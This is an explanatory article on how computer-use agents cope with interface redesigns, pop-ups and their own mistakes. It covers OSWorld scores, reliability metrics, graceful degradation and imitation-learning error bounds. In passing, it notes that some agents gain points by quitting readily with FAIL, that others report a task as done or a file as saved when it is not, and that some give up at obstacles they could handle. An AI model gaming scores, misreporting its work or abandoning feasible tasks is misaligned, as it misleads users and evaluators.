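# Robustness of computer-use agents: changing interfaces, unfamiliar applications and failures in mid-task

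## How computer-use agents work and why interface changes matter

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a graphical interface on a desktop, the web or a phone. A person gives it an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent clicks, types and scrolls in the same programs the person would have used. It is built around a large multimodal model, a neural network that takes in text and images and produces text. Some agents are little more than that model. Others, called agentic frameworks, combine several models, commonly one that plans and another that finds things on the screen.

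Computer-use agents are useful because much software has a screen for people and no convenient way for other programs to control it. But screens change. Vendors move buttons, websites put up cookie notices, and a window that opened in one second yesterday takes five today. Loosely, an agent is robust if it still completes its task under such conditions, or at least fails without causing further problems.

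### One cycle of the loop

Suppose an agent is told to save a letter open in LibreOffice Writer, a free word processor, as a Word file named "letter-final". The agent starts by taking a screenshot. From the instruction and the screenshot, the model produces an action, such as pressing Ctrl+Shift+S, and a small program around the model carries it out. The next screenshot shows a "Save As" window. The model produces the new file name, then a click at the pixel coordinates of the Save button. In Writer, that click can open another window asking whether to keep the Word format or use the program's own. While that window is open, the file has not been saved. The agent can safely stop once it has taken another screenshot, confirmed the format and found the new name in the title bar.

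The agent observes, decides and acts, repeating this cycle until it ends the run or uses up its steps. In OSWorld, the test environment most of the field uses, each action is a short piece of Python code that moves the mouse or presses keys. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added three special actions in *OSWorld*: WAIT, DONE for a finished task and FAIL for one the agent judges impossible. They allowed 15 steps per task.

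That step limit also restricts how much an agent can recover from, because every misclick and every correction uses a step. Most recent entries on the official leaderboard have 100 steps. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 42.9% of tasks with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better with 100 steps (35.6%) than with 50 (35.8%). Presumably extra steps help an agent that can recover from its mistakes, but not one that keeps repeating the same click.

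### Observations and grounding

A screenshot is the closest thing to what a person sees, but the models of 2024 read screenshots poorly, so developers also supplied text. On the web, an agent can read a page's HTML, the code the browser uses to draw it. On desktops and phones, it can read the accessibility tree, the structured description of an interface that screen readers use. Raw trees are very large, so Xie and colleagues kept only each element's type, name, text, position and size. Another method, Set-of-Marks, draws numbered boxes on the screenshot so that the model can answer "14" instead of working out coordinates. In Xie and colleagues' tests, GPT-4V solved 5.26% of tasks from screenshots alone and 12.17% with the tree added. The leading general models on the current leaderboard work without the tree.

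The changes an agent notices depend on how it observes the interface. A new colour scheme alters every screenshot but not the accessibility tree. Rearranging a page's HTML may leave its appearance unchanged, which is a problem only for an agent that reads HTML. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* that a person watches the screen continuously, while an agent using screenshots sees only separate still images. The agent can therefore miss a "Saved" message that appears for two seconds between screenshots.

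Grounding is the step from an intention such as "press Save" to the right element or coordinates on the screen. In 2024 it was the weakest step. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed runs and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the agent had made a good plan. After a miss, the agent tended to click repeatedly until it ran out of steps, or to open an unrelated program by mistake and fail to get back.

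Grounding has improved a great deal since. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can locate elements in screenshots of professional software. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, reports a score of 92.7%, compared with 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the test uses still images, so elements can't move after the model has seen the screen and before it clicks.

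### The formal model

Researchers usually describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions by an agent that cannot see the whole situation. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) write it as M = ⟨S, O, A, T, I, R⟩.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the file-saving example |
|---|---|---|
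| S | The states the computer can be in, including everything off-screen | Files on disk, open programs, the clipboard |
| O | The observations the agent can receive | Screenshots of the desktop |
| A | The actions open to it | Clicks and key presses |
| T | The transition function: for a state and an action, the probability of each next state | After the click on Save, the format window opens, perhaps late |
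| I | The possible instructions | "Save this as a Word file called letter-final" |
| R | The reward function: a number from 0 to 1 for a run, given the instruction | 1 if the right file exists at the end |

A task is a starting state plus an instruction, x = (s₀, I). The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions. One run of the policy produces a trajectory τ, the full sequence of the agent's observations and actions (formally, states and actions). The usual aim is to maximize the expected reward E[R(τ, x)]. Xie and colleagues had used a simpler transition function T, in which each action has exactly one result. The probabilistic version suits real software better because the same click can land just before or just after a window finishes loading.

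A redesign leaves the instruction and the goal the same but changes the picture that goes with a given state. It often changes T as well, so that a click at (300, 540) that used to press Save now presses Cancel. A policy that clicks a fixed location for a given picture then stops working, but one that looks for the control that saves should still work.

### How a program checks the result

OSWorld scores a run with a script that inspects the computer afterwards. For the letter, such a script would fetch the file and compare its contents with a reference copy. OSWorld's 369 tasks use 134 different checking functions, which test, for example, whether Amazon's cookies are gone from the browser or whether a spreadsheet holds the correct table. Since only the end state counts, the agent may take any route to it. The reward is 1 for success, 0 for failure or, on some tasks, a fraction for partial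 success.

Thirty of the tasks are impossible by design, for instance because a feature they require no longer exists, and an agent scores on these by choosing FAIL. Xie and colleagues noticed that some agents, such as Gemini Pro working from screenshots, chose FAIL very readily and so gained points on the impossible tasks. An agent that simply quits gets the same mark as one that investigated and correctly concluded that the task was impossible.

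### The older problem: scripts that break

Interface changes caused failures long before computer-use agents existed. Companies have for years automated office work with scripts that replay clicks and keystrokes, and web developers test their sites by replaying recorded sessions. These scripts need a locator for each element, which can be an internal name, a visible label, a position in the HTML or a pair of coordinates. If a developer renames or moves the element, the locator matches nothing or, worse, a neighbouring button. The script doesn't include the purpose of the click, so it can't use that purpose to find the right element.

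OSWorld provides a good record of such breakages because its setup and checking programs are scripts. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes about 300 faults collected over the benchmark's first 15 months, which a team of about ten spent roughly two months repairing. Websites had changed their HTML, so checks that relied on page structure failed. Speedtest.net had dropped the export function that one task needed. Another task's setup pressed the down arrow eight times, a hundredth of a second apart, to put the cursor on the ninth line of a document. That works only if LibreOffice Writer has finished loading, and the first launch of LibreOffice on the cloud machines could take a minute. The repairs included checking a page's address instead of its HTML, accepting approximate matches, and waiting for a program to open before sending keystrokes.

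This is a repair log, not a controlled study. Its 300 faults also include vague instructions and overly strict grading, and they aren't counted by cause, so the log can't be used to work out how often scripts break. It does show how scripts break in software that a capable team was actively maintaining.

Agents were meant to solve this problem by choosing their target afresh from the current screen at every step. A moved Save button should make no difference, and a slow window should require only one WAIT action. In an early test, however, Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which a GPT-4V agent did fairly well, with 50.79% success, and at the start of each they moved the window, shrank it to its minimum size or cluttered the screen with irrelevant programs. Success fell by 60 to 80 percent, which must be a relative drop given the starting point, and leaves roughly 10 to 20% of tasks solved.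 The agents could sometimes switch between windows but failed to maximise a shrunken one. Because the sample is small and GPT-4V is long obsolete, the result is better evidence that agents can fail when the interface changes than of how today's agents behave.

Liu and colleagues instead kept the agent constant and changed the interface. They built pairs of interfaces with similar functions, where one of each pair had more visible states, steadier layouts, explicit controls for going back or clearer documentation. These changes raised success rates by up to 46 percentage points on tasks they had designed to depend on the altered parts of the screen. The agents ran on small models such as Qwen-3-VL-8B and GPT-5.4-Mini, and a frontier model might well gain much less.

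### OSWorld, AndroidWorld and their scores

*Windows Agent Arena* (2024), which introduced a similar benchmark for Windows, credits OSWorld as the first to put agents inside a real computer operating system and AndroidWorld, by Rawles and colleagues, as the first to put them inside a real mobile one. OSWorld runs mainly on Ubuntu Linux inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the tester can restore to a stored state after each run. Its tasks use everyday programs such as the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird mail client, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. Of the 369 tasks, 101 involve more than one application. Many tasks begin in the middle of someone's work, with files already open.

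Computer science students who had not used the software before solved 72.36% of the tasks, and most comparisons use this novice score as "human performance". The best model of April 2024 solved 12.24%. The table shows how scores have risen since then. Its figures from 2025 on are for OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of the benchmark.

| Date | System | Tasks solved | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
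| April 2024 | GPT-4 with accessibility tree | 12.2% | 15 |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | 150 |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, best of ten attempts | 72.6% | 100 |
| May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.6% | 100 |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | 100 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 100 |

The laboratories' own scores fall in the same range. R&D World (2026) collected them from system cards and launch documents: 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5. Steel.dev, which tracks agent benchmarks, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 86.1%.

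By autumn 2026, AI labs were turning to the successor benchmark, *OSWorld2.0*, whose 108 workflows take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, with partial credit, on the subset that needs no internet, and lists no OSWorld-Verified result for the model. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% without. Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading, however, so the two models' scores are not comparable.

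### Why the scores leave robustness open

The founder of the company behind the 90.2% agent regards 90% as the line between an experiment and a product that industry can rely on. 赵 (2026) quotes this claim in a Hangzhou news report, *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军*, and attributes the result to the company's scheduling system, which splits up tasks, calls tools and repairs errors. The score is weak evidence that the system is good at repairing errors, though it may well be, because OSWorld does little to cause them.

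Each task starts from the same stored state, with the same program versions and window layout, so the Save button stays in the same place from one run to the next. Some tasks use live websites, which were a main source of instability. The 2025 repairs replaced heavily protected sites, made the setup wait for slow programs and installed missing fonts. These changes were right for comparing models, but they also removed many of the problems that occur on an ordinary office computer.

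Most entries near the top of the leaderboard, including the 90.2%, rest on a single run, which is the only reason their standard deviation is listed as 0.0. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran Agent S3 with GPT-5 ten times on each task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times. When they made cosmetic changes to the environment that had no bearing on the tasks, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three of its runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5 showed a smaller decline, which was not statistically significant, and Kimi 2.5 hardly changed from an already low level.

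A success rate also doesn't show how an agent failed. When an unexpected window blocks a solvable task, an agent that stops and reports the problem scores 0, and so does an agent that declares DONE without having saved the file. If the second agent also overwrote the original letter, resetting the virtual machine erases that damage.

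## Definitions of robustness and graceful degradation

Whether a computer-use agent counts as robust depends on what has changed around it and what it is supposed to preserve. Researchers define both differently, so the same agent can do well under one definition and badly under another.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose the agent has to save a letter as a Word file, and the maker of the word processor has permanently moved the Save button without changing how the program stores files. In the formal model M, this redesign changes the screenshots and the transition function T, but not the instruction or the reward.

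*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes a clean version of this test for agents that read text instead of screens. It renames the commands in two existing sets of tasks and adds a layer that translates the new names back, so the underlying task stays identical. An agent that uses an old name gets an error, which stops it from relying on names it memorised in training.

The user may instead have a different word processor. The purpose of the task stays the same, as do the mouse and keyboard, but the states, the screen images and the effects of most actions are new. The program that computes the reward usually needs rewriting too, because the new application stores its files and settings elsewhere.

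A passing disturbance, such as a pop-up that covers a button or a window that loads late, is a smaller change. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *RealGUINoise*, a benchmark of such disturbances, that the instruction, the intended outcome and the success criterion all stay the same. T and the observations differ for a few steps, and the old model applies again once the agent has closed the pop-up or waited.

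Finally, the agent may already have made a mistake, such as saving the letter over another file. M has not changed, but the agent has to continue from a bad state with its own mistake in its history. A tester can create this situation by choosing a different starting state s₀.

| Change | What stays fixed | What differs in the formal model |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting redesign of the same application | Its functions, the instruction, the goal | The picture that goes with each state; T for clicks at given coordinates |
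| Different application with the same function | The purpose of the task; mouse and keyboard | S, O and T; usually the program that computes R |
| Passing disturbance | The instruction, the goal, the interface before and after | T and the observations, for a few steps |
| Error already made | All of M | The state the agent continues from, and its history |

The boundaries between these categories aren't sharp. An advertisement is a temporary disturbance, but an agent that clicks on it makes an error of its own. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) describes another case that is hard to classify, in which usage history and personal content give each user a lasting version of the same application. Robustness studies have mostly looked at synthetic or short-lived changes.

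Other researchers classify changes by the part of the formal model they affect. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which tests agents that call software tools, describes how a test can differ from reality in each part: noisy text in the observations, distracting extra tools among the actions, temporary errors in the transitions and misleading information about rewards. *AndroidReality* (2026) uses three classes for phone agents: state, action and transition. It puts font size and screen orientation under "state", although they mainly affect what the agent sees, so its labels don't exactly match those in the table above.

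The sorting matters because the classes affect agents differently. All eight open-source agents in *AndroidReality* did worse under disturbance. Changes to font, theme or orientation lowered their scores by fairly similar amounts, while changes to transitions lowered one agent's score by 2.27 points and that of another from the same model family by 29.54. A single robustness score would therefore depend heavily on the mix of changes tested.

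### Five definitions of robustness

Most benchmarks define robustness as the average performance an agent retains. Wu and colleagues, for instance, measure how well an agent maintains its performance under disturbance. An average is easy to compute and fine for ranking models, but it can hide a change that the agent cannot handle. Suppose an agent solves 88%, 86% and 30% of tasks on three redesigns of the same program. Its average is 68%, but a company that has installed the third redesign would see it solve only 30% of tasks.

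A worst-case definition would give this agent 30%. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) develops a related idea for decision models of the kind used here. Start with a policy, the observation function Z₀ it was designed for (the probability of each observation in each state) and the largest loss of value Δ that the user will accept. The problem is then to find the largest deviation δ for which the loss stays within Δ:

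V(Z₀) − V(Z) ≤ Δ for every observation function Z within δ of Z₀.

The worst-case score is a guarantee, unlike an average. But computing it requires writing out Z₀ as a set of probabilities, which nobody can do for a real desktop. In practice, testers can only try some redesigns and report the worst result, and the true worst case may be lower. They also have to limit the family of environments sensibly, because every agent scores zero if the family includes a word processor that cannot save.

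Another definition requires the outcome of each task to be the same before and after a change. If an agent starts failing ten tasks after a redesign and starts completing ten others, its average success rate stays the same, but users who relied on the tasks it now fails are worse off. Testing for this takes several runs per task, because a single success followed by a single failure may be chance.

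A stricter definition requires the agent to follow the same path. *GUI-Robust* (2025), a dataset of interface anomalies, has only one reference trajectory per task. It lists this as a limitation and favors an interactive test that scores agents on reaching the goal and recovering from errors. Wu and colleagues measured how far an agent's paths with and without a disturbance diverge. They used edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of steps into another. Even when the agent succeeded in both cases, the average difference was 0.81, or roughly eight edits for every ten steps.

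Some of that difference probably has nothing to do with the disturbances. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that agents repeating an identical task tend to choose the same types of action but in a different order. Closing a pop-up also takes an extra click, so an agent that kept strictly to its old path would fail. Keeping to the same path is therefore a poor requirement for robustness, but the path is still worth recording because a long detour gives an agent more chances to do damage.

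The last definition is the ability to recover, which is the probability of success from a state in which something has already gone wrong. If an agent rarely reaches such states on its own, testers have to put it in them deliberately to observe recovery.

Engineers would separate external faults from an agent's own errors. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines robustness as "dependability with respect to external faults", which covers redesigns and pop-ups. An agent's own misclick has an internal cause, so recovering from it would count as fault tolerance, a broader term. Research on computer-use agents generally uses "robustness" for both, and the distinction hardly matters to a user. If the agent will work unattended on a payroll system, worst-case performance and the ability to recover matter more than average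 performance.

### The robustness ratio

The robustness ratio is the usual measure of how much average performance an agent keeps when conditions change. It is the success rate under the changed conditions divided by the success rate under the original ones. Suppose agent A falls from 90% to 72% and agent B from 40% to 36%. A's ratio is 72/90 = 0.80 and B's is 36/40 = 0.90, so B counts as more robust. But A solves twice as many tasks as B on the changed interface, so A is the better choice. Subtracting the two rates also favors B, because A loses 18 percentage points and B loses only 4.

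The ratio could matter when predicting performance in much harsher conditions. If every further change of the same severity reduced each agent's success rate by the same proportion as the first, B would overtake A at the seventh change. By then both would solve about 19% of tasks, so neither would be very useful.

Part of the problem is that the two agents solve different tasks. In a test of 100 tasks, for example, B might solve only the 40 easiest, while A solves those and 50 harder ones. After the change, A may still solve all 40 easy tasks but lose 18 of the harder ones. On the tasks both agents originally solved, A's ratio is then 1.00 and B's is still 0.90. Comparing the agents only on these shared tasks is fairer, but it discards more than half of A's results.

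Low success rates also make the ratio noisy. Assuming independent runs, the standard error with 100 tasks is about 0.06 for A's ratio and 0.16 for B's, so the difference of 0.10 between them could easily be due to chance.

Even a useless agent can have a perfect robustness ratio. On OSWorld, an agent that immediately chose FAIL on every task would score 8.1%, because that share of the tasks is impossible. If the same tasks remained impossible after a redesign, it would score 8.1% again, and its ratio would be 1.00. For these reasons, a ratio should always come with both success rates and the number of tasks.

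### Graceful degradation in engineering

The robustness ratio measures how often an agent still succeeds, while graceful degradation mostly concerns what happens when it can't. The idea of graceful degradation comes from dependability engineering, the study of computer systems that people can justifiably trust despite faults.

Herlihy and Wing (1991) formalised the idea in *Specifying graceful degradation*. They arranged a program's possible specifications in a lattice, ordered from stricter to weaker, and matched each specification with a set of constraints. The program follows its preferred specification while it can satisfy the strongest set. If a network failure, for example, makes that impossible, the program falls back to a weaker specification that also permits behaviour they call "undesired but tolerated". One of their examples involves choosing the oldest unlocked item from a queue.

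In this tradition, degraded behaviour has its own specification. A program isn't degrading gracefully if it deviates, even slightly, in a way nobody decided to tolerate. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007), in *Graceful Degradation Via Versions*, explain why fault-tolerant systems still need such a specification. A fault-tolerant system is correct only under assumptions about failures, typically a limit on how many happen at once. If those assumptions fail, the system may depart from its specification or become completely unavailable.

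Shelton and Koopman (2002), in *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, define a system as degrading gracefully if its usefulness falls gradually as parts fail. Specifying a response to every combination of failures is impractical for a large system, so they tried to avoid this by dividing the system's functions into critical and optional ones. In their example, if the component that collects a lift passenger's requests fails, the lift stops at every floor. This is slow, but people still get where they are going.

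They also proposed a measure that divides log₂ of the number of working configurations by the number of components. It runs from 0, where any single failure stops the system, to 1, where any remaining part is of some use. For a lift in a ten-floor building, their method of counting gives about 0.86. Counting configurations treats a broken button light and a broken motor alike, so the lift scores this high even though the failure of any one of twelve components, including the drive motor and the emergency brake, takes it out of service.

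Engineers still use both ideas. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) describes cars that shut down less important applications to keep the important ones running. *HiLO* (2026), a system for overloaded online services, has six product states, from L₀ (least degraded) to L₅ (most degraded). Its designers define the states and check the loss of quality in advance.

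### More than a gentle curve

Graceful degradation has to hold within each run, so it can't be inferred from a success rate, measured over many runs, that falls slowly as conditions get worse. Suppose an agent's success rate goes from 90% to 85% to 80% as a tester adds more pop-ups. In every failed run, the agent could still have destroyed the letter it was working on and reported success.

A computer-use agent degrades gracefully if it loses function in proportion to the disturbance, keeps what it has already achieved, does no damage and reports what it failed to do. Avižienis and colleagues have terms for most of these properties. A system that loses some functions but still offers a useful subset has suffered a partial failure and is in a "degraded mode". They define integrity as the absence of improper alterations to the system, and call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable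 extent, all minor. A failure is "signaled" or "unsignaled" depending on whether the system warns the user.

Their degraded modes include safe shutdown, so an agent that meets a login page it can't pass, leaves the files in order and tells the user what remains undone can have degraded gracefully without completing any task. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, go further and argue that a system should count as having behaved successfully if it recognises that its reasoning lacks support and hands over to a human. This is right only when the agent can't continue. Avižienis and colleagues call a warning without a failure a false alarm, and an agent raises one when it gives up at a cookie notice it could have dismissed.

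Stopping isn't always safe either. If an agent is moving a folder by copying each file and then deleting the original, stopping halfway leaves the user with two incomplete folders. An evaluation therefore needs to record more than that the agent stopped, though how to classify the ways a run can end is a separate scoring problem.

*Benign Failure Models for Shared Memory* uses "graceful degradation" in a different sense, in which a composite system degrades gracefully if, when too many of its components fail, it fails only in the same way as they do. This suggests a useful test for agents. If a save command returns an error message and the agent then tells the user that it has saved the letter, the agent fails the test because it has hidden a failure that the command reported.

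*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu, Koe and colleagues, 2024) treats degradation as a temporary weakening of requirements, which the system should strengthen again when conditions allow. For example, an agent that switches to keyboard shortcuts while a menu is frozen should be able to go back to the menu once it works again. Where full recovery is impossible, Lin and colleagues want a program to reach an acceptable state and behave much like the original.

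The specification is the hardest part to carry over to computer-use agents. HiLO's designers chose their six states in advance, but a user who asks for a Word file called "letter-final" hasn't said what to do if Word export is broken. Saving the letter in the program's own format might be a sensible substitute, but it would be useless if the user has to upload the letter to a website that accepts only Word files. The agent has to guess or ask which weaker result the user would tolerate.

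### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest attempt so far to turn these engineering ideas into measurements for AI agents. They surveyed practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing and chose four dimensions of reliability. Consistency means behaving the same way on repeated runs. Robustness means maintaining performance when conditions change. Predictability means recognising when one is likely to fail, and safety, in their narrow sense, means that failures cause limited harm. They divided these dimensions into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

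| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 minus the average divergence between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average edit distance between runs, scaled to the longer run |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative variation in costs such as time and money |
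| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool failures ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with altered data formats and tool interfaces ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
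| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (0 or 1) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule violation |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations, among tasks that have one |

The outcome metric is 1 for a task on which an agent always succeeds or always fails. If the agent succeeds in three of five runs, the metric is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured only by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from this average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would otherwise receive an excellent score.

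They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so they used the other 26.

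Each model did each task five times, with randomness set to zero where the model allowed it. For the robustness tests, GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of every instruction, with typos and abbreviations. A separate program injected timeouts, server errors and other faults into tool calls with a probability of 0.2. The environment test changed date formats and names, such as "flight_number" to "flightNumber". After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o judged rule violations and their severity.

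Over the two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, so a model that could solve a task often failed it on another try. Fault and environment robustness were close to their ceiling for most models, but rewording still caused problems. Most leading models handled it on τ-bench, while several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to search for something different.

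Newer models, especially Claude models, were better at estimating their overall success rate but not reliably better at telling which tasks they had failed. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating failed tasks from successful ones. The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds remained the most common violation.

### What the near-perfect robustness scores mean

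The good result on faults is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. According to the published pseudocode, when a fault occurs, the injector retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, before the agent sees an error. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so the agent sees an error in only about 2% of all calls. If the experiments ran this way, about four in five runs with ten tool calls contained no visible fault, and a high score mainly shows that the agents did well when they encountered few or no errors.

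The rewording result has the opposite problem, because some of the variation may come from the rewordings. In one example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and asks directly about Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. GPT-4o was instructed to preserve all information, but the only filter described removes formatting debris and very short texts, so other rewordings may have lost a detail and made the task harder.

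More importantly, these are mostly text and tool-calling tasks. The τ-bench agent changes a booking by calling a named function, so it never has to find a button. Renaming a data field is a mild change for a language model that can read both names, but an agent that clicks a button needs new coordinates when the button moves. The agents in *AndroidReality* often clicked where a button had been before the layout changed, missed, and tried the same spot again. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only a small part of what agents meet in practice. Their near-ceiling scores shouldn't be assumed to hold for computer-use agents, though agents in both settings are inconsistent between runs.

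### Does capability make reliability redundant?

One could object that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. An agent that solves every task is perfectly consistent, and it is also perfectly calibrated if it always states full confidence. If so, developers should simply make agents more capable.

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only as accuracy approaches 100%. Current models are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep building harder benchmarks. Until then, two models with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which its users can learn to avoid, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

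For consistency, the objection is stronger than the reply suggests, because a high success rate leaves little room for inconsistency even when it is below 100%. If an agent's average success rate is p, its outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2p − 1)². That minimum is 0.04 at a success rate of 60%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggested that this is because large models can solve a task in more ways. Frequent failure may be part of the explanation, because the minimum in the same formula is also high for bad agents (0.36 at a success rate of 20%). A model that improves from 20% to 60% can therefore lose consistency just because it fails less often. This effect can't explain much of the slow progress in overall reliability, though, since outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of that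 score.

For robustness, the objection fails even if an agent's score is perfect. An agent could solve all of OSWorld's tasks on its one fixed set of screens and none of them after a redesign. Rabanser and colleagues make this point only briefly, but it is their better argument because it will still hold when scores are close to perfect. Their main argument gets weaker as models improve. The best agents have little left to gain on OSWorld, although they complete a much lower share of OSWorld2.0 workflows in full, which supports Rabanser and colleagues' prediction about harder benchmarks.

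If "capable" means succeeding under all the conditions an agent will meet, a test on one fixed set of screens doesn't measure capability. A defender of the objection could say that an agent which fails after a redesign was never capable, but someone would still have to change the screens to find out. Pan and colleagues want testers to state the conditions beforehand, and think a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a range of operating conditions and evidence for the exact system in use. Rabanser and colleagues think definitions of failure and operating conditions are still too unsettled for AI agents in general, and that measurement should go ahead in the meantime. The requirement seems manageable for a narrow job. A company could specify which versions of Writer the agent must handle, at which window sizes and with which kinds of pop-up, and count any overwritten file as a failure.

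## Theory: how errors accumulate or are repaired over many steps

A requirement such as "never overwrite a file" is harder to meet in a long task than in a short one, both because a long task has more steps and because one mistake can make the next more likely. A program that labels photographs can get one wrong without affecting the next, but a computer-use agent's actions partly determine what it sees next. Suppose it clicks Cancel instead of Save in a "Save As" window, and the window closes without saving the document. The people who recorded its training examples always clicked Save at this point, so the agent may never have seen this situation and is more likely to make another mistake.

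### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for agents that learn by copying an expert. Take a task of T steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. If the agent departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, then

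J(agent) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The square arises because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can then spoil all the remaining steps. With ε = 0.1%, the extra cost is at most 0.9 for a 30-step task and at most 90 for a 300-step task.

This is a worst case, but some problems do behave this way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence and each prediction becomes the input for the next. With the same ε, the paper's formula gives about 0.46 expected mistakes over 30 steps and 37 over 300, roughly 80 times as many. The bound soon stops being informative at higher error rates. With a 2% error rate and 318 steps, T²ε is 2,022, although the cost can't exceed 318.

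Imitation doesn't always carry this penalty. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses agents that minimise log loss, which penalises an agent for giving the expert's action a low probability. Developers commonly fine-tune language models this way. For n demonstrations by an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, and a set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's, the result is

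D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n, with probability at least 1 − δ.

D is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much the agent's complete runs differ from the expert's. The length of the task doesn't appear. The two results are compatible because Ross and Bagnell hold the error rate per step fixed, while the newer analysis holds the number of demonstrations fixed, and longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from. Both assume that the agent works in the same environment as the expert. After an interface redesign, the error rate may be much higher from the first step.

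### DAgger and its assumptions

Ross and colleagues proposed to train the agent on the states it reaches by itself, including those that follow its mistakes. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works like this:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy attempt the task, and save the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
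4. Add the answers to the earlier data, train a new policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

In early rounds the expert can take over some of the steps, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with irrelevant states. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

J(agent) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + O(1).

Here ε_N is the error of the best single policy on the states collected over N rounds, and O(1) is a term that doesn't grow with T. The quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u stays constant, the extra cost grows in proportion to the task length T.

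The improvement depends on mistakes being repairable. When an agent opens the wrong window, an expert needs only a click or two to get back, so u is small. When it overwrites the only copy of a letter, even an expert can't finish the task, so u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger also needs an expert who can advise on any state, and a policy that does well across all the collected states. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which large neural networks don't have, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them, though DAgger is still a sensible method.

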